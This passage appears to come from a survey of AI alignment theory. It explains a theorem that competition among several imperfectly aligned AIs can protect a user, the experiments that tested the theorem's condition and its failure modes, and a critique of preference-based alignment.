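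If the condition holds, Collina and colleagues proved that in every equilibrium the user gets at least as much as she would from a single perfectly aligned AI, minus 2ε. Utilities run from 0 to 1, so with ε = 0.05 she loses at most 0.1. She doesn't need to know the weights. The result comes in three versions, which ask different things of her:

- She talks to all the AIs and responds in the best possible way. This version requires that a perfectly aligned AI could have taught her exactly which action is best.
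- She honestly reports her estimates in each round and then makes a noisily rational choice. An aligned AI need only teach her roughly what each action is worth, but the guarantee loses a little more than 2ε.
- She tests all the AIs, picks the one that serves her best, and uses only that one. This version makes no further assumption about the evidence.

In the second version, honest AIs report how much they think each action is worth to the user, even though their own goals differ from hers. Competition can thus give an agent a reason to use its knowledge of her preferences in her favour, which the agreement theorems do not. But Collina and colleagues rely on the substitutes condition to show that honest talk would teach her enough, and their bounds are very loose. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires the parties' estimates to agree to within one millionth. With two possible actions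 and a 10% chance of failure, the formula allows up to 60 trillion rounds to reach that agreement.

### Evidence for the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of AIs can match a person's values better than any one of them. They asked a language model to rate 1,000 moral scenarios, and treated one set of instructions as the user and 100 rewordings of it as misaligned AIs. The best mix with non-negative weights had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single AI's. The simulated user was also a language model, so the result shows little about people.

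Another experiment used films, with average ratings from real viewers in place of the user. The best mix reduced the error by about 75%. A simple average of all 100 AIs did worse than the best single one, so the choice of weights matters. A further experiment compared nine language models with randomly chosen respondents on public opinion surveys. Again, the best mix consistently fitted people's answers better than any single model.

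These tests measured average error, but the condition as stated limits the largest error for any action and state. A mix could halve the average error and still be badly wrong about a rare case. Collina and colleagues note that when a user picks one AI, the mix only has to be close on average over the outcomes that occur in equilibrium and those a perfectly aligned AI would bring about.

The guarantee itself was tested by calculating equilibria for small games in which the user picks one of up to six AIs. The user always got at least as much as the theorem guarantees, and usually more. In most cases, adding a second AI helped significantly. One game used film ratings and the others used invented payoffs, and none involved real AI companies.

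### How competition can fail

The guarantee depends on the AIs responding to one another. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability ⅔. The judge's payoff is 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. It equals the sum of the lawyers' payoffs, so the condition holds exactly.

Suppose each lawyer plans as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor says nothing, because a judge who knows nothing more will convict. The defence lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. When the judge hears "innocent", guilt and innocence are equally likely, and she acquits in a tie. Her average payoff is 5/3 instead of 2, no better than if she had convicted everyone. If the prosecutor noticed what the defence was doing, he could double his payoff from 2/3 to 4/3 by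 revealing the truth. Asking several AIs the same question therefore doesn't secure the benefit unless their makers take the competition into account.

Biases that all the AIs share are also a problem. Suppose every medical adviser overvalues prescribing any drug by 0.2 relative to advising exercise. No weighted average removes this bias. The constant in the condition can split the error evenly, but that still leaves ε at 0.1, so the guarantee allows the patient to lose up to 0.2.

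Collina and colleagues suggest that many independent attempts to build an aligned AI could satisfy the condition if their errors average out to zero. By their formula, about 530 AIs would be enough with ten actions, 100 states, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure. But companies often use similar data and training methods, so their AIs' errors are unlikely to be independent, and adding more AIs with the same error wouldn't help.

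The model also assumes a common prior that everyone knows, a user who draws correct conclusions from what she hears, and AIs that have reached an equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute. Each AI must commit in advance to how it will talk. Collina and colleagues think this commitment assumption fits current AIs, whose weights stay fixed after release, but suggest that cheap talk may be a better model for agents that change over time.

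### Whether preferences are the right target

All these models assume that each outcome has a numerical value to the person, even if the agent doesn't know it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this assumption is often false and that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant.

One reason given is that people may have values they can't weigh against each other. Suppose a person has to choose between visiting her sister and volunteering at a shelter, and finds neither better. If she valued the two equally, a small bonus, such as a free lunch at the shelter, would settle the choice. If it doesn't, no single number for each option can describe her preferences.

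Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so an agent may ask a person about a preference she hasn't formed yet. Preferences change over time and between situations, and it is unclear which ones an agent should satisfy. Expected utility theory doesn't rule out any preferences as unacceptable, so an agent that only satisfied preferences would help a spiteful user as readily as a kind one.

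One proposal is that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. A good assistant might point out that a message is cruel before sending it, even if the user would prefer it to go out at once.

The objection is strong for an assistant that advises people on their whole lives, but much weaker for the tasks in most of the experiments described so far. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an agent can learn a reward function for a narrow task if people are willing to weigh the task's outcomes on one scale. Someone who wants onion soup for dinner can usually weigh the outcomes that way.

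A better target wouldn't remove the two obstacles either. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) distinguishes three sources of misalignment: the agent's objectives, the information available to each side, and the choice of whose interests count. He argues that a system with a perfectly specified objective can still fail because people can't monitor or verify what it does. His point also applies to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal, though he wasn't replying to it. A robot that follows the standards of a good assistant still has to find out whether its user is allergic to nuts, and those standards don't determine who grinds the coffee.

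Nayebi's framework could include such a standard as an objective that equals 1 if an action meets it and 0 if not. A person and an agent who accept the same standard could exchange evidence about whether an action meets it. But if they disagree about what the standard should be, they are estimating different functions and would have to negotiate.
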